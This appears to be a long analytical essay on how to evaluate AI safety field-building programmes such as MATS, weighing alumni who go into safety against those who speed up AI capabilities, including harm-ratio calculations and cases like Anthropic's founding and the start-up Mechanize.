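Kidd went further on The Cognitive Revolution, arguing that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd's example was RLHF, which its developers meant to steer models towards what people want. It also made the models useful enough to sell, which drew in money and sped up AI development. Kidd doubts that safety research can avoid such feedback unless a trusted team works in secret until the end.

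If Kidd is right, no coding scheme can perfectly separate safety work from capabilities work, but the distinction is still worth keeping. Pretraining a frontier model and studying the internal workings of an older one have very different effects on how fast AI improves, and most jobs are easier to classify than RLHF was. An evaluator can put the ambiguous jobs in their own category, then count them as safety, capabilities or a mixture to see whether the answer changes.

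Alumni also change the work they do, which a single survey can't capture. In 2024, 29% of MATS's respondents were independent researchers, many of whom would eventually need a new grant or an employer. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and now found living on short grants too stressful. A researcher inside a lab can switch from a safety team to a product team, or back, without changing employer or title. MATS sometimes describes its 80% figure as the share of alumni who "now work" in safety and sometimes as the share who "have gone on" to it, and these two shares will increasingly differ as alumni leave the field.

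### What a better count would take

A good way to measure this would be to list everyone who began the programme, including dropouts, look up those who don't reply, and keep anyone who still can't be found in the denominator as unknown. At ten minutes each, looking up MATS's 450 or so alumni would take one person only about two weeks, and Clay got through more profiles than that as part of a summer project.

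Evaluators then need to classify each job by what the person does, and record the employer and team separately. Two people should classify the jobs independently, without knowing which programme each person attended, and publish their rules and how often they disagreed. Someone who spends half the week on pretraining would count as half a capabilities worker.

The programme would repeat this after, say, one, three and five years, and add up the time alumni spent in each kind of work instead of recording only their current jobs. Three years on a safety team followed by one year on pretraining would then count as three years of safety work and one of capabilities work. These totals would also give an evaluator the years of work needed for a model like the Center for AI Safety's.

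To find out whether the programme changed where alumni went, an evaluator needs to compare them with people who nearly attended, and MATS has such a group. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If 10% of the fellows and 9% of those who never got off the waiting list later did capabilities work, the programme would have caused about one percentage point of the fellows' 10%, and the rest would have happened anyway.

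Applicants left on the waiting list ranked lower than those who got in, so the two groups are not perfectly matched. But according to the 2026 analysis, what applicants submit explains at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate them, which suggests that many of the 63 could have changed places with someone who got in. Comparing applicants just above and just below the score needed to reach the final round wouldn't work here, because mentors ranked almost nobody who had only just passed.

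One cohort is too small to show reliably whether the rates differ. If the true rates were 10% for fellows and 5% for the waiting list, the evaluator would expect about 13 people against 3, a gap that could easily appear or disappear by chance. The evaluator would need around five cohorts of this size to have a good chance of detecting the difference. MATS planned three programmes for 2026, so it could recruit that many people in under two years, though their careers would take longer to develop.

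Some people on the waiting list will also get into MATS at a second attempt or attend a similar fellowship. About a fifth of the people in Clay's dataset had attended more than one fellowship. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds to a field with many other programmes, which is close to what a funder deciding on its next grant needs to know. It would be much less useful for estimating what would happen if all the programmes closed.

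## Weighing one capabilities researcher against one safety researcher

Whether eight safety hires make up for one capabilities hire depends on the harm ratio. Suppose a programme adds S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers. (C stood for cost in the earlier sum, but here it counts people.) If each safety researcher does one unit of good and each capabilities researcher does h units of harm, the harm ratio is h and the total is

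S − h × C,

which is positive when

**S / C > h.**

If a programme produces eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, its net effect is negative only if a capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as a safety hire does good. This test ignores cost, so a programme that passes it may still be a poor use of money.

### Counting only the careers that changed

S and C are the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers a programme added, which alumni counts don't measure. If a fellowship has 100 alumni, with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities, the break-even point depends on what those same people would have done without the fellowship.

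| Without the programme | Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added | Harm ratio at which good and harm cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in either | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 60 in safety, 9 in capabilities | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 60 in safety, 5 in capabilities | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 76 in safety, 2 in capabilities | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 60 in safety, 20 in capabilities | 20 | −10 | None |

In the last row, the fellowship draws ten people away from capabilities work, so both of its effects are good and its net effect is positive at any harm ratio. All five rows describe the same alumni, so a survey of their current jobs could not show which row is correct.

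### MATS's defence

In 2023 MATS replied to critics of rapid field-building in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

MATS also tried to deter people who weren't committed to safety. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through safety channels, and its application form required serious engagement with safety questions. Its stipends were well below what the median scholar could have earned as an industry intern.

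These are reasonable points, but "AI or machine learning" is a broad category. Someone who would have worked on medical imaging and now does pretraining is still in that category, yet the programme may have greatly changed their effect on AI progress. Low stipends mostly deter people who can already get an industry internship, and are less likely to deter people who need research experience to get one. MATS also paid substantially more than comparable academic posts.

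MATS estimated that one additional median scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers, a harm ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left. MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. At its ratio, five of them would cancel the work of at most one safety scholar.

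Kidd went further in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, putting the break-even point closer to 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher (a harm ratio of 0.01), while allowing that 10 "isn't crazy". If the figure is 100, the harm done by ten capabilities alumni is a tenth of the good done by one safety alumnus.

Kidd didn't explain the new figure, and the 2023 reasoning doesn't fit MATS's alumni well. Of the three people known to have described their work as capabilities research in the 2024 survey, two were doing pretraining at Anthropic. The median capabilities researcher may well be harmless, but someone who passes MATS's selection and then joins a frontier lab is unlikely to be the median researcher.

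### Ten to one or seven to one

A commenter on Bergal's post defended MATS by pointing out how neglected safety is, using made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field. The capabilities field grows by only 5%, to 10,500, while the safety field grows by 50%, to 1,500. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers therefore falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

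This test is very hard to fail. The proportion improves whenever a programme adds more than one safety researcher for every ten in capabilities, which amounts to a harm ratio of 0.1. A programme that sent 500 people into safety and 4,900 into capabilities would pass, despite increasing the capabilities workforce by 49%.

The proportion is the right measure if safety and capabilities are in a race. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) models such a race. In the model, a fixed amount of research remains before someone can build AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, and another fixed amount before someone can make it safe. The outcome depends on which is finished first. If each field's progress is proportional to its size, making both fields 5% larger brings both finishing dates forward but doesn't change the order.

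Yet Gooen and Shovelain derive a much stricter test from this model. In their example, 200 units of capabilities research and 2,000 units of safety research remain to be done. A project must produce more than ten units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research (a harm ratio of 10), or the world will need an even higher proportion of safety research afterwards. If each alumnus produced one unit of research, a programme with eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher would fail this test.

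The two tests differ a hundredfold because the commenter compares the programme with the work the world is doing now, while Gooen and Shovelain compare it with the work that remains. If nothing else changes, safety research finishes well after capabilities research in their comparison, and the programme only narrows the gap. But if a much larger safety effort might start later, it is worth preserving time for that effort, and the stricter test makes more sense.

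Plausible harm ratios run from 0.01 to 10, a thousandfold range, while the estimates of MATS's alumni ratio differ only sevenfold. Better alumni data would be useful, but it wouldn't settle an argument between people whose harm ratios are at opposite ends of that range.

### When speed matters

Adding people can't speed up every kind of safety research. *A note about differential technological development* gives the example of a problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many researchers can share 900 of them, but the remaining 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes it impossible to solve the problem in time, even if researchers finish all the shareable work in return. Once enough people are doing the shareable part, another safety researcher adds nothing, so the harm ratio has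 no upper limit.

This example depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it is three years away, nobody would have finished the 25-year pieces anyway, so losing a few more days makes no difference to them. Some safety research also has to wait for better models. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that useful experiments on debate between AI models began only once models could debate well enough. For research like that, extra time is worth more after the models arrive.

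Going slower can also prolong exposure to danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger that builds up each month a powerful model is in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends longer there. If the only danger were a constant state hazard, delay would make a catastrophe more likely, and an extra capabilities researcher would slightly reduce the risk.

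Delay helps in Gan's main scenario, where the two hazards contribute equally. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan took both figures from another group's worked example and does not present them as forecasts.

### What one researcher adds

The harm done by a capabilities hire depends on how much one person speeds up AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate this. If a lab spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises its research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. One more researcher among 10,000 therefore adds about 0.003% to the total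 research effort.

Gan models computing power and leaves out staff, but the scenario has the same proportions as the commenter's example, with labs using 50% of their computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety. We can apply the model to the 500-and-500 programme by assuming that people supply a third of the effort on both sides, and that a percentage increase in effort has the same effect as an equal percentage increase in computing power.

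The 500 capabilities hires then bring the end of the 18 months forward by just under three days, or about eight minutes per hire, and raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. The 500 safety hires lower that chance by about 1.6 points. The harm ratio is about 0.12, within MATS's 2023 range.

This result only weakly supports MATS's figure, because it comes largely from the starting ratio of ten to one. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns in Gan's model, so extra effort does more in the smaller field. Someone who thinks most safety research achieves nothing would calculate a much higher harm ratio from the same eight minutes.

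People may also supply much less than a third of the effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts with a model in which progress depends only on computing power, so halving the growth in computing power halves the rate of progress. Adding human labour to the model reduces the slowdown only from 50% to about 45%, which implies that labour accounts for roughly a tenth of progress.

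If people play a smaller role in research, a capabilities hire does less harm. A safety hire also does less good, unless safety research depends more on people than capabilities research does. It probably does, since much of it uses models well behind the frontier.

### Scale and automation

In the discussion under the same post, Bergal responds to worries about acceleration by arguing that AI now attracts enormous interest and resources from people with no particular concern about catastrophe. New programmes will therefore probably speed up AI much less than early ones may have. For most programmes, Bergal expects the gain in people working on catastrophic risks to far outweigh any acceleration.

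Staffing figures support the first part. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a workforce of 10,000 gains 500 people in 16 to 26 days. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field, so safety is not becoming less neglected.

The size of the AI industry makes each capabilities hire's contribution small, but it doesn't follow that a safety hire contributes more, because each safety hire's contribution may be small too.

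AI systems now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in one survey estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic reported a gain of roughly 4 times. One more researcher still adds the same percentage to total output as before if AI multiplies everyone's output equally, but adds less if AI replaces researchers.

There are signs that AI is replacing human researchers' work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that AI's contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers thought abundant AI labour might make AI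 progress 2 to 20 times faster.

Automation also shortens the period in which a new researcher can make a difference. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year might never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The same would apply to new capabilities researchers, so both the good and the harm would shrink. The harm ratio would fall if safety workers stayed useful for longer than capabilities researchers. This could happen in policy or public communication, where several commenters expected humans to keep contributing.

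### Safety work that speeds up AI

So far each safety hire has counted as purely good. Suppose instead that a safety researcher also speeds up AI by a fraction f of what a capabilities researcher does. Each safety hire is then worth 1 − f × h, and the condition becomes

**S / C > h / (1 − f × h).**

If f is a half and the harm ratio is 0.12, the break-even point rises only from 0.12 to 0.13. At a harm ratio of 1, it doubles from 1 to 2. At a harm ratio of 2 or more, every safety hire does at least as much harm as good, so no number of them can make up for a capabilities hire. People who think capabilities work does little harm can therefore ignore this side effect, but those who think it very harmful need to consider what kind of safety research a programme teaches.

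Kidd gave RLHF as an example of such work, but told The Cognitive Revolution that somebody else would probably have developed it soon anyway. Kidd also thought the safety field was then too small to have done much with an extra year or two. The first argument reduces the credit for RLHF's safety benefits as much as the blame for its harms. The second gets weaker as the field grows, because a larger field can do more with extra time.

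Another commenter on Bergal's post objected that some alignment work should count as capabilities work because its methods make today's models reliable enough to deploy but won't work on much more powerful ones. An evaluator who reclassified half of the 80 safety alumni on these grounds would have 40 people in safety and 50 in capabilities, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 0.8. That would still pass easily at a harm ratio of 0.12, but it would fail at 1.

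### Whether the lab would have hired someone else

If labs have a fixed number of posts, an alumnus who gets one displaces the runner-up. If the runner-up would have been 90% as productive, the lab gains only a tenth of the alumnus's output, but the runner-up may then take a job at a rival lab and displace somebody there. The chain ends when someone leaves the industry or never enters it. The industry's total gain is the difference in productivity between that person and the alumnus, which is usually more than the first lab gained.

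If labs hire everyone who is good enough, a new hire displaces no one and the industry gains one full researcher. Labs that double or triple their staff in a year seem closer to this case. The argument that labs "would have hired someone anyway" is therefore a weaker defence of a programme that trains unusually able people than of one whose graduates resemble the other applicants.

Safety organisations also have runners-up who could fill their posts. If they have more good applicants than posts, this replacement may reduce a programme's benefit more than its harm. Suppose each safety hire adds only a fifth of a researcher because a nearly equal candidate was available, while each lab hire adds a whole one. The eight-to-one ratio then becomes 1.6 to one.

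### A few very influential people

MATS and Kidd both compared median researchers, but the total effect of a programme depends on averages. A few people can pull the average far above the median, and 80,000 Hours argues that the best performers in AI safety are considerably more productive than their peers. The same is probably true in capabilities. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured efficiency gains come from growing computing power rather than from numerous separate innovations. If so, most researchers may contribute little to algorithmic progress while a few contribute a great deal.

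If the 80 safety alumni and nine of the 10 capabilities alumni are typical, then at Kidd's harm ratio of 0.01, the tenth capabilities alumnus would have to do about 8,000 times as much harm as a typical one to cancel the good done by the safety alumni. At a ratio of 0.12, about 660 times as much would be enough. An ordinary employee is very unlikely to have that much influence, but someone who starts a lab or invents a training method that every lab adopts might.

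Safety alumni can be exceptional too, as Hobbhahn's founding of Apollo shows, but the good done by exceptional safety researchers need not equal the harm done by exceptional capabilities researchers. The 45 or so MATS alumni in capabilities are too few to show how large the average harm is. If one person in a thousand does most of the damage, a group of 45 will usually not include that person, and the programme will look less risky than it was.

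## AI companies founded by people from the safety community

An alumnus who founds an AI company creates jobs, raises money and decides what the company builds, while one who joins a lab fills an existing job. One founder can therefore matter more than all the alumni of a programme who join labs as employees.

If each capabilities hire brings powerful AI forward by about eight minutes, as estimated earlier, a company that brought it forward by a month would do as much harm as 5,500 capabilities hires. With a harm ratio of 0.12, that would cancel the work of about 660 safety researchers.

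Take a fellowship that adds 80 people to safety and 10 to capabilities. If there is a chance p that it also leads to such a company, and the company does as much harm as K capabilities hires, the expected total is

80 − 10h − p × h × K.

The table gives the value of p at which this reaches zero.

| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the company | Break-even chance at a harm ratio of 0.12 | Break-even chance at a harm ratio of 1 |
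|---|---|---|
| One month | 12% | 1.3% |
| Six months | 2% | 0.2% |
| One year | 1% | 0.1% |

These figures are very rough because they extrapolate from an estimate based on a three-day shift to a whole year, and they assume the fellowship changed all 90 careers. If it changed only a quarter of them, the break-even chances would be a quarter as large.

Suppose a fellowship has a 1% chance of producing the founder of an AI company, and that company would speed up AI by a year. About 99 of every 100 such fellowships would have a good record and produce no founder, so an evaluator who studied a few of them would approve of them all. But at a harm ratio of 0.12, the 100 fellowships together would have no net benefit on average. If the rare company made AI safer, the same calculation would raise the programme's estimated value.

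### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who worry about field-building often point to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A New York Times account, summarised in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, describes how the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes a critic who thinks the safety and effective altruism communities played a substantial part in founding all three, and that this had a large effect on when powerful AI will arrive.

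DeepMind's link to these communities is Shane Legg, one of its founders. *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, describes Legg as an early member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed the dangers of AI. Legg had also given talks about those dangers before founding the company. But DeepMind was founded in 2010, before effective altruism was an organised movement and before any of today's main AI safety funders were making grants in the field. By 2018, one of Legg's co-founders, Demis Hassabis, held almost all the executive power. DeepMind might still have been founded without Legg's worries about AI.

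OpenAI followed in 2015. Some of its backers feared AI, but its clearest link to a safety funder is a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, which came too late to have caused the founding. The safety community probably affected OpenAI more through the researchers who went to work there.

Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety community. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the main donors to AI safety, invested in its first funding round. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy advised Moskovitz to invest. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

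Tallinn has since written that the founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. He allows that sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. As an investor, Tallinn has an obvious reason to believe that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, though several other groups that left OpenAI did raise venture capital. If Tallinn is right, the donors affected who owned Anthropic more than whether it existed.

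None of the three companies came out of a training programme like those funders now pay for. An evaluator can count them against field-building only by including the ideas, friendships and private investments that surrounded it.

### Whether Anthropic's founders sped up AI

Most of the evidence that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development comes from their time at OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed OpenAI to scale up its first language model into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. He justified this partly as safety research, telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He also helped to release a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, and many academics learned from it how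 far the approach might go.

Other safety researchers at OpenAI then developed RLHF for language models, which helped lead to ChatGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. One of those researchers, Geoffrey Irving, moved to DeepMind, persuaded colleagues there that they were falling behind, and helped start the company's first large language model in 2020.

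Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that some early progress is justified because it prevents an "overhang". If researchers leave cheap improvements undiscovered, they could find them all at once when investment surges, and AI would then advance more abruptly. *What just happened?* replies that early progress usually speeds up later progress, and that people used the overhang argument to defend whichever part of AI they wanted to work on.

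The researchers could also argue that someone else would have done the work. This may well be true of any one of them, but the most likely replacement was often another safety researcher at a rival lab, who could make the same argument. An evaluator can accept this argument when judging one career, but not when judging the whole movement, because the movement includes both people. For the movement, the alternative is a world in which companies such as Meta or Google's other AI teams led the field, and nobody knows how fast they would have progressed.

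On balance, there is good evidence that Anthropic's future founders sped up the development of language models. There is less evidence that founding Anthropic sped it up further, since most of them would presumably have continued similar work at OpenAI. The company added a competitor, but *What just happened?* credits it with holding back its own chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT was released. The essay also does not claim that faster progress has been bad for the world.

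### Counting costs and benefits equally broadly

A 2026 commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that the founding of the three companies was, "loosely construed", the result of this kind of work. The commenter wasn't sure the foundings should count, but argued that if they do, field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts costs this broadly must count benefits just as broadly. Habryka's examples were a public record of having worried about AI early and for altruistic reasons, and a community that people turn to when they want to understand what is happening. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect is negative.

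Bergal agreed with Habryka's reasoning and was more confident about the result. Bergal thought a world without the movement would face the same risks with less awareness of them, and that the slower pace would not have given society much more time to prepare. Bergal did not estimate how much time it would have given.

Habryka's rule of counting indirect benefits as broadly as indirect harms is sound. Someone who blames the movement for DeepMind because Legg read LessWrong should also credit it with the civil servant who takes AI risk seriously because of a book by another LessWrong reader. The commenter left out such benefits, but they might be too small to change the conclusion.

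The harm and the good may also differ in how much would have happened anyway. Say the labs did 100 units of harm and the movement did 100 units of good. If other companies would have caused 90% of the harm and other people would have done 50% of the good, the movement added 10 units of harm and 50 of good, for a net effect of +40. With the percentages swapped, the net effect is −40. Nobody in the exchange estimated either percentage.

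Some of the benefit depends on the harm. An early warning about AI is more useful if AI arrives soon, so the movement may get credit for preparing people for a problem that its own members brought closer.

Bergal's comparison is useful for judging the past, because the same fear of AI motivated both safety researchers and some of the labs' founders, and it is hard to imagine a history with only the researchers. But a funder choosing its next grant can pay for some kinds of work and not others. Bergal accepts this, and encourages even sceptics to look for specific projects they would support.

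Habryka's rough rule for sorting projects is that bad ones mostly send people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, while good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand AI accurately. Habryka claimed to be able to predict fairly confidently which classes of project would turn out badly, but did not list them in the thread. A funder could test the rule by having several people who don't know how old grants turned out use it to sort them, then checking whether the "bad" group produced more capabilities work.

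### Mechanize

The clearest recent case came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI to help people forecast its development. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $4.1 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2025 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had recommended three earlier grants to Epoch, and the four grants total $13.2 million.

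In April 2025, three Epoch staff members, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI models, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Safety funders had helped to pay for the jobs in which the founders built their expertise and reputations. Alumni of a fellowship could follow the same path, although Epoch is not a training programme.

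*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports the public reaction to a start-up that wanted to replace every human worker. People in the safety community objected more to where the founders had come from. The day after the launch, Jeroen W wrote in *Jeroen W's Shortform* that he feared a repeat of Anthropic, and asked the founders to explain in writing why they thought the company would do more good than harm. All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers* reports that Habryka took the news as confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. Another critic said the founders had damaged trust and made it harder for funders to support forecasters with varied opinions.

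Others saw no betrayal, because the founders had long doubted the main arguments for AI risk and had said so openly. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said that its staff hold a range of views and that Sevilla had become more sceptical of AI risk. One commenter asked whether a group whose views change should offer to return unspent donations. Such a change could matter for Epoch's donors because the group was raising money in early 2023 for a period that ran to September 2025.

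Open Philanthropy does not seem to have commented publicly on the founding of Mechanize. One critic accused it of funding the company, then conceded that it had not knowingly done so. The critic still thought Open Philanthropy's money had probably paid the founders while they developed the ideas behind Mechanize, but had no proof that they had begun building the company at Epoch.

Mechanize has not failed commercially, although one sceptic thought it strange at the time to treat it as a serious source of acceleration, since most start-ups with huge ambitions fail. A Chinese report, 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), gives its valuation in April 2026 as $500 million. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its AI's coding. Under the terms being discussed, Google would hire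 some of the staff and license the technology, while Mechanize would stay in business and keep the right to sell to others. Google has since completed the hiring deal, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu has worked at DeepMind since August.

The price shows that Google expected to gain from the deal, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it. If Mechanize only helps Google catch up with its rivals, the most advanced models may not improve much faster. But if several labs use its simulated workplaces to train better models, the effect could be far larger than that of 35 ordinary hires. A survey of Epoch's former staff would miss this larger effect, since it would list Besiroglu as one person at a frontier lab, just like a newly hired engineer.

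### Forecasting the next company

No evaluator seems to have published a forecast of this effect for a field-building grant. The Center for AI Safety's models have no term for it, and Bergal's expectation that acceleration will be small is about programmes in general. Tallinn has written that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators often discuss whether a project's effect is even positive.

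A forecast could start from

**E = N × p × q × d,**

where N is the number of participants, p is the programme's addition to each one's chance of founding an AI company, q is the chance that such a company becomes influential, and d is its net effect if it does.

To estimate p, a programme would need a list of every company its alumni have founded, including the failures, and the same list for applicants who narrowly missed a place. The founding dates of the three labs, about five and a half years apart, allow a crude check on p and q together. The 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 would fill 20 fellowships of 100 people. If the community kept founding frontier labs at the old rate, and fellowships were responsible for all of them, about one fellowship in 110 would lead to a new frontier lab.

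That is probably much too high for frontier labs. No fellowship produced the first three, and a new competitor now needs far more money. It may be too low for companies that sell tools to the labs, since Mechanize went from launch to a deal with Google in 17 months with a few dozen staff.

The hardest term to estimate is d, because evaluators disagree about its sign as well as its size. They could still forecast events that are easier to check, such as whether, within three years, any alumnus will found a company that sells training tools to a frontier lab. Over several cohorts, they would learn whether their estimates of p and q were accurate.

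A funder might also try to reduce p by asking people what they think of AI risk before funding their work. A funder could have learned a good deal about Epoch this way, because the founders' opinions were public. But a forecasting group that hires only people who are worried about AI will produce forecasts that others won't trust. Asking is less risky for a fellowship, although applicants can usually guess which answer the organizers want.

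## Lending credibility to AI labs

Field-building can also strengthen an existing lab by making it look more trustworthy. Suppose three graduates of a fellowship join a lab's safety team. An alumni count records three successes, but the lab can also point to its larger safety team when recruiting engineers or lobbying lawmakers against a rule.

Credibility does harm when a lab hasn't earned it, which critics call safety-washing. But if a lab is more careful than its rivals, a good reputation helps it win staff and customers. So an evaluator has to judge the lab as well as the grant.

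A programme can add to a lab's credibility by vouching for people the lab then hires, using lab staff as mentors, or supplying safety hires and research that the lab can cite in public.

### Credentials

Employers can see from a place on a selective fellowship that somebody has already picked this person from a large field. An evaluator could measure how much labs rely on this by comparing how often they interview equally skilled applicants with and without the fellowship on their résumés. Nobody seems to have done this, so the nearest evidence is what alumni believe. In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Some gave more than one answer. The counts cover all employers, so they don't show how much any of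 this helped people get into labs.

Evaluations should count the skills a fellowship teaches separately from the credential it provides. A fellow who learns to run better experiments does better safety work anywhere. But if the fellowship's name only decides which of two equally good applicants gets a job, nobody else gains. The credential adds value only when it helps an employer hire someone better than it otherwise would have, and it can help a pretraining team do this as easily as a safety team.

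In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) mentions reports of people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a fast track into a lab. This is hearsay, but the MATS survey suggests that applying for this reason would be sensible.

### Mentors from the labs

When a lab researcher mentors on a respected safety programme, the programme gains some of the lab's prestige and the lab gains some of the field's approval. If this approval matters, fellows with lab mentors should think better of the labs, or apply to them more often, than similar fellows with mentors elsewhere. Fellows partly choose their mentors, so an evaluator would have to ask fellows what they think of the labs both before and after the programme.

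Douglas's impression is that community-building programmes place a "huge premium" on mentors from frontier labs. Constellation also has many desks for lab employees. Douglas also has the impression that junior safety researchers are too cautious about criticising those labs, though this caution may not come from mentoring, since anyone who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to be polite about it.

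Lab mentors don't always steer people towards labs. Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS and encouraged him to start Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Joe Benton, whom Anthropic listed as a mentor for its own fellowship in January 2026, left the company in August to join METR, another outside evaluator.

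### Fellowships that labs run themselves

Anthropic announced its fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research with mentors from the company. By late 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of those from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on safety. That is about 70 people if all 200 have finished the programme, and fewer if some have not.

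Anthropic's January 2026 advertisement gives a higher figure, over 40%, but that figure counts full-time offers rather than acceptances and covers fewer fellows. If the pilot had as many fellows as planned, 40% of them would be only four to six people.

The fellowship is partly a long job interview, and its advertisement asked for people who would be interested in a permanent job at Anthropic. Constellation, one of the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, handled the applications and interviews and hosted fellows in Berkeley. Anthropic may pay the full cost of this service, but if it doesn't, charitable money is subsidising a lab's recruitment.

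Some fellowships with Anthropic's name on them are not about safety. A careers notice from the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks, including "ML Systems & Performance" and "Reinforcement Learning" alongside safety and security. Its link for more information leads to the announcement of the safety fellowship, so a student could easily mistake all five for safety programmes.

Another fellowship is for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other experts. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they will "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their fields, partly by building environments for training it. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times what a safety fellow earned at the January 2026 rate, though Anthropic asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Better reasoning might help AI models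 do safety research, which the advertisement lists among the fellowship's subjects. An evaluator should still put this fellowship in the ambiguous category, because it makes Claude more capable regardless of what people use Claude for.

Douglas has heard people complain that Anthropic's fellows mostly don't do safety work, and these people worry that saying so would antagonise the company. Much of the fellows' published work suggests otherwise. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, including a tool for auditing models and a study of how one model can pass hidden traits to another. Nobody outside the company can check what the other fellows did.

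### Who believes the reputation

To show that safety hires improve a lab's reputation, an evaluator would have to find the lab citing them and somebody who was persuaded by it. Such citations are easy to find. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic advertised residencies for professors, founders and senior engineers at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and cited the fellowship as evidence of how quickly newcomers can contribute.

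Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, writes that this reputation was the main reason Coxon joined. Coxon did pretraining research at Anthropic too, then resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. But if Coxon would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, then OpenAI lost the researcher Anthropic gained, and the harm depends on which company one would rather see ahead.

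Safety researchers also respond to a lab's reputation. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety could become more important in competing for AI talent.

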